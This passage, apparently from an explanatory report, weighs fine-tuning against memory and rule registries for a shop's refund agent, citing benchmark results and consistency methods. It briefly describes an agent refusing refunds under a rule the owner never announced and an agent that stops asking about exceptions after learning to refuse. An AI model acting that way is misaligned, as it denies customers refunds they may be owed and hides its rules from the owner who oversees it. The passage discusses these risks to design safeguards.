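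Training sometimes works better than memory, though. On a benchmark of learning from feedback, Li and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while all six search and memory systems they tried scored slightly or clearly below the untrained model. Those systems stored past interactions rather than scoped rules with checks, so the result is only weak evidence about how well a good registry would work.

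Vahdat and Vaezipoor note that people tend to correct the same behaviour repeatedly, and that only the final correction matters. A developer who trains on the shop's message history therefore has to find and remove every outdated example first.

### Does a trained rule pass the legal tests?

Training can help an agent apply the announced rule and treat like cases alike. Paired Decision Distillation directly improves consistency across like cases by training agents to respond to an item's status rather than its resemblance to an earlier item.

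But a trained rule is not written down where anyone can find it. If the agent refuses refunds on activated downloads because of a pattern in its training, it is applying a rule the owner never announced. The owner should therefore keep the written rule in the registry and draw both the training examples and the tests from it. For each decision, the harness should record which adapter was loaded and which version of the rule that adapter was trained on, so that nobody leaves an outdated adapter running.

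Training on actions alone also produces no reasons for the owner to check, so the payment tool still has to require a reason before each refund. An agent that has learned to refuse may also stop asking about exceptions, so its training and tests should include cases where the right answer is to ask the owner, such as customers with scratched discs.
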